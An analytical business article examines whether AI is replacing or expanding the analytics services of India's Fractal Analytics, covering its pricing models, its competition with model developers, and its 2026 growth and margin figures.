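So far, better AI has both helped Fractal's business and replaced part of it. AI is removing some of the work Fractal used to sell, as its chief executive admits, but it is also leading clients to order new work. The new work has more than made up for the losses, but revenue is growing by only about 10% a year at constant currency, or 20% in rupees. Velamakanni says growth averaged 30% over the previous decade.

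### How AI could replace the work

In the freight project described earlier, Fractal built a model that flags sea shipments likely to end up going by air. An AI agent can now write much of the code for such a model. The manufacturer could keep Fractal but ask to pay for fewer hours, give the job to its own staff and an agent, or buy a ready-made agent from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Fractal would lose part of its fee in the first case and all of it in the other two.

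Fractal's own research suggests that agents can do a good deal of this work. In March, Fractal reported that PiEvolve, its machine-learning agent, was the first to score above 60% on MLE-bench, OpenAI's test built from past data-science competitions. The score overstates how much of a client project PiEvolve could do alone, because competitions come with prepared data and a clear measure of success, which a company's problems often lack. But the test does cover building models from data, which Fractal has sold since it began.

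Velamakanni expects some work to disappear. According to Fractal, he said on the July results call that one-off analysis and building dashboards were "going to go to zero", if they had not already. He expects other work to survive but shrink, because a job that once took a year might take a month. He said the work that will disappear is much smaller than the new demand, but gave no figures for either.

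In its prospectus, Fractal Analytics warned that competitors might copy its AI solutions and that it could lose clients if it did not keep improving them. Companies routinely include such warnings, and this one is about rival suppliers, not clients who do the work themselves. But AI that makes software cheaper to write also makes it cheaper for both rivals and clients to copy.

### How AI could bring in more work

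Cheaper AI makes more projects worth doing. If a forecasting system would save a client $700,000, the client would not pay $1 million for it but would pay $500,000.

Projects can also grow in scope. On Fractal's May call, *Q4 and FY2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Velamakanni said that clients who once wanted a better model of how prices affect sales now want Fractal to rebuild their whole process for setting prices and promotions. Heads of HR, who rarely hired Fractal before, now ask for help reorganising work around agents.

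Large companies also have trouble using AI without help. Their data is scattered across many systems, and an AI agent needs access to it, an explanation of what it means and limits on what the agent may do. Velamakanni said in March that AI did not yet match human accuracy consistently enough for many business uses, so Fractal designs its systems to let people approve or override decisions. He expects less need for such checks as models improve, so some of this work may be temporary. By November he was describing models as "more capable every week and cheaper every quarter", according to Business Standard.

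Whether better AI raises Fractal's revenue from hourly work depends on how much extra work clients order. That revenue is the number of projects times the hours per project times the hourly rate. At the same hourly rate, Fractal needs twice as many projects to earn the same amount if the hours per project fall by half, and ten times as many if they fall by 90%.

Velamakanni thinks demand will easily pass that mark because he estimates that the world needs 1,000 times as much software. He made the same argument in NDTV Profit's *100x Growth Possible Despite AI Deflationary Pressures* (2026), an April interview he gave as the new chairman of NASSCOM, India's technology industry association.

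Even if he is right about the need, companies may not pay to meet it, or may meet it without hiring outsiders. Suppose a client that used to buy one system from Fractal now wants ten, and builds nine of them with its own staff and AI agents. Fractal still has one project, but with a tenth of the hours, so its revenue from the client falls by 90% while the client's use of AI grows tenfold.

### Who keeps the saving when labour falls by half?

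How Fractal charges determines who benefits first. In a hypothetical example, a project takes 10,000 hours, which cost Fractal $50 each, and the client pays $1 million. AI then cuts the work to 5,000 hours. In the subscription case, the $1 million is a yearly fee for a product, and the hours are what Fractal spends each year running and supporting it.

| How the client pays | Price after the change | Fractal's labour cost | Fractal's profit (was $500,000) | Client's saving |
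|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour, at $100 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Fixed price | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 | None |
| Fixed price, next contract, after bargaining | $600,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 | $400,000 |
| Subscription, until renewal | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 | None |

Under hourly billing, Fractal's profit halves even though its staff have become twice as productive. The client no longer pays for the hours saved, which had cost Fractal $250,000 in labour and earned it $250,000 in profit. Under a fixed price, Fractal keeps the whole labour saving until the client asks for a new quote. Any new price below $750,000 leaves Fractal with less profit than it made before AI.

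A subscription protects Fractal in the same way until renewal, when the client can bargain or leave. With a subscription, Fractal can also sell the same product to a second client with little extra labour. The example leaves out the cost of the AI itself, which would reduce the saving in every case.

Fractal still earns 58% of its revenue from contracts priced by the work put in, so much of its business is exposed to the first outcome, which is why management wants to change the contracts. Bhat, then the chief financial officer, said in March that Fractal could use its own productivity tools on output-based projects and keep margins high. Contracts tied to the client's results were still "quite limited".

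IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) describes BNP Paribas India's review of September-quarter results at 15 Indian IT companies. The review found that AI work was growing, but that clients were demanding the productivity gains from AI for themselves, which shrank older contracts and pushed prices down. These companies are mostly broader IT firms than Fractal, but like Fractal, they sell engineers' time to large foreign clients.

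Fractal hopes to benefit from the same pressure. Velamakanni said in May that companies were asking Fractal to modernise their technology for 50% to 75% less than other service providers would charge. Fractal can grow by taking such work from bigger IT firms, even if clients spend less overall. But a rival with the same tools could make a similar offer to Fractal's clients.

### Will OpenAI and Anthropic sell to Fractal's clients directly?

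Anthropic already offers a data-analysis plug-in in Fractal's field, which was among the plug-ins behind February's sell-off. Anthropic and OpenAI also have businesses that help large companies use their models, so they can compete with Fractal in services as well as software.

An analyst raised this threat on the March call. Velamakanni expected "some competition" but thought the model developers would find it extremely hard to rebuild a large company's workflows themselves. He said Fractal had designed Cogentiq, its agent platform, so that new OpenAI or Anthropic models would help Fractal rather than threaten it. Cogentiq runs on other companies' models, and clients pay the developers directly for using them. A better model therefore improves Cogentiq at no cost to Fractal. But it also improves the developer's own agents, so it does not necessarily put Fractal further ahead.

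A stronger argument for Fractal is that Cogentiq works with models from several developers. Velamakanni said in July that clients want to stay in control even if they lose access to a particular model. OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason than Fractal to sell a platform that makes it easy to switch to a competitor's models.

He also counts Fractal's familiarity with clients' private data as a defence, but the clients own that data and can show it to another supplier or to their own agents. Fractal's knowledge of how a client sets prices or plans deliveries is harder to transfer, especially for its largest clients, which it has typically served for eight years or more.

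For now, Fractal is working with the model developers. Fractal (2026) announced in July that it had become a preferred services partner in Anthropic's Claude Partner Network, and it also has a partnership with OpenAI. Five of its largest deals in April to June came through partners, which also include the data-platform company Databricks. Velamakanni said partners now decide who is "in the room" for the biggest contracts, although they had brought in little of Fractal's revenue so far. The partnerships are valuable but risky because a model developer that introduces Fractal to a client could later introduce someone else or send its own engineers.

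Velamakanni says one of the largest American technology companies chose Cogentiq for marketing work after spending three months evaluating agent platforms. In November he said Cogentiq had beaten every alternative, including systems clients built themselves, in many competitive situations. It had just over ten clients in July, too few to show that most large companies would choose it.

### What the figures for 2026 show

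Several of Fractal's figures should move in different directions depending on which effect is stronger.

| Figure | If replacement is winning | If growth is winning | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth at constant currency | Falls towards zero or below | Rises well above 10% | 10.3%, July to September 2026 |
| Revenue per billable employee, without currency effects | Falls | Rises | About flat, year to March 2026 |
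| Gross margin, without currency effects | Falls | Rises | Down about 2.4 points, April to June 2026 |
| Revenue from licences and contracts priced by output or results | Stalls | Rises towards the 60% target | 42% in July 2026, about 40% in May |
| Products' share of revenue | Stays small while services shrink | Rises towards 20% | 4%, July to September 2026 |

Fractal says its revenue per billable employee, meaning staff whose work clients pay for, rose 5% to ₹7.5 million in the year to March 2026, but the weaker rupee accounts for nearly all of that rise. Total revenue grew 19% in rupees and 13% at constant currency, so the currency effect alone would have raised revenue per employee by about 5%. Either AI had not yet made Fractal's staff much more productive, or they were doing more work and clients were getting the benefit through lower prices.

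Bhat said that price rises, higher productivity and the move to output-based contracts together added 1.5 percentage points to gross margin in January to March. He listed no such gain for April to June. This suggests that Fractal kept little of any new saving from AI that quarter, though one quarter is too short to show a trend.

Fractal has meanwhile kept hiring. It had 5,254 employees in March 2025 and, according to Fractal, more than 6,000 people by June 2026. Headcount therefore grew by at least 14%, while quarterly revenue grew by only about 10% at constant currency. The 6,000 figure is rounded and may include some contractors, but headcount growth clearly did not lag revenue growth, as it would if AI were letting Fractal do much more with the same people. Bhat described the extra hiring as preparation for future growth.

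The differences between industries fit both arguments. Technology companies are the clients best able to build AI systems themselves, and Fractal does more of its work for them under input-based contracts. If AI were replacing Fractal, revenue from technology, media and telecoms would probably fall first, and that is the only one of its four main industries where revenue has been shrinking. Velamakanni attributes the decline to individual clients' problems and to big technology companies' spending on data centres, and he could be right. On the results calls from March to July, he did not blame OpenAI or Anthropic for any lost work.

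Healthcare fits the growth argument more closely. Revenue there rose 79% in the latest quarter, and the large new healthcare contract Velamakanni reported on the July call involves modernising the client's data and building the systems its AI will run on.

AI alone does not explain Fractal's slow growth, because at least one competitor is growing much faster. Business Today's *Persistent Systems shares* (2026) reports that revenue at Persistent, one of the companies Everest compared with Fractal, rose 20.8% at constant currency in July to September, twice Fractal's rate. Acquisitions may have contributed, but large companies were evidently still hiring outside engineers. Velamakanni said in July that demand was strong but competition was increasing, and he blamed the technology division's results mostly on Fractal's own execution.

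Selling more products would make Fractal less dependent on billing for people's time. In May Velamakanni said he wanted licences to provide 20% of revenue by 2030, up from about 3%. Licences have a gross margin 25 to 30 percentage points higher than output-based work, so reaching that target would make Fractal considerably more profitable. But if product revenue keeps rising by 39% a year and total revenue by 20%, products will make up only about 7% of the total in four years. To reach 20%, product revenue would have to grow by almost 80% a year.

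### What a return to 30% growth would require

In a July interview with NDTV Profit, *Can Fractal Analytics Return To 30% Growth* (2026), Velamakanni declined to give a forecast but said he would be happy with growth above 30% a year and wanted to achieve it consistently. He called Fractal an "AI-first" company that combines older predictive models with generative AI and agents. To speed up growth, he has reorganised its sales around redesigning clients' business processes, building the data systems those processes need, and changing how clients' employees work.

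If revenue per employee stayed flat, growing 30% a year would require Fractal to add about 1,800 people in the first year and more than double its workforce in three. It added 615 people in FY25. That much hiring would be odd for a company whose tools are supposed to reduce labour. Velamakanni said in April that technology companies were taking on fewer new graduates, partly because of AI.

The alternative is to earn more from each employee. If Fractal increased its workforce 10% a year, revenue per employee would have to rise about 18% for total revenue to grow 30%. A weaker rupee could provide part of that if the target is in rupees, but the rest would have to come from products, higher prices or AI savings that clients let Fractal keep.
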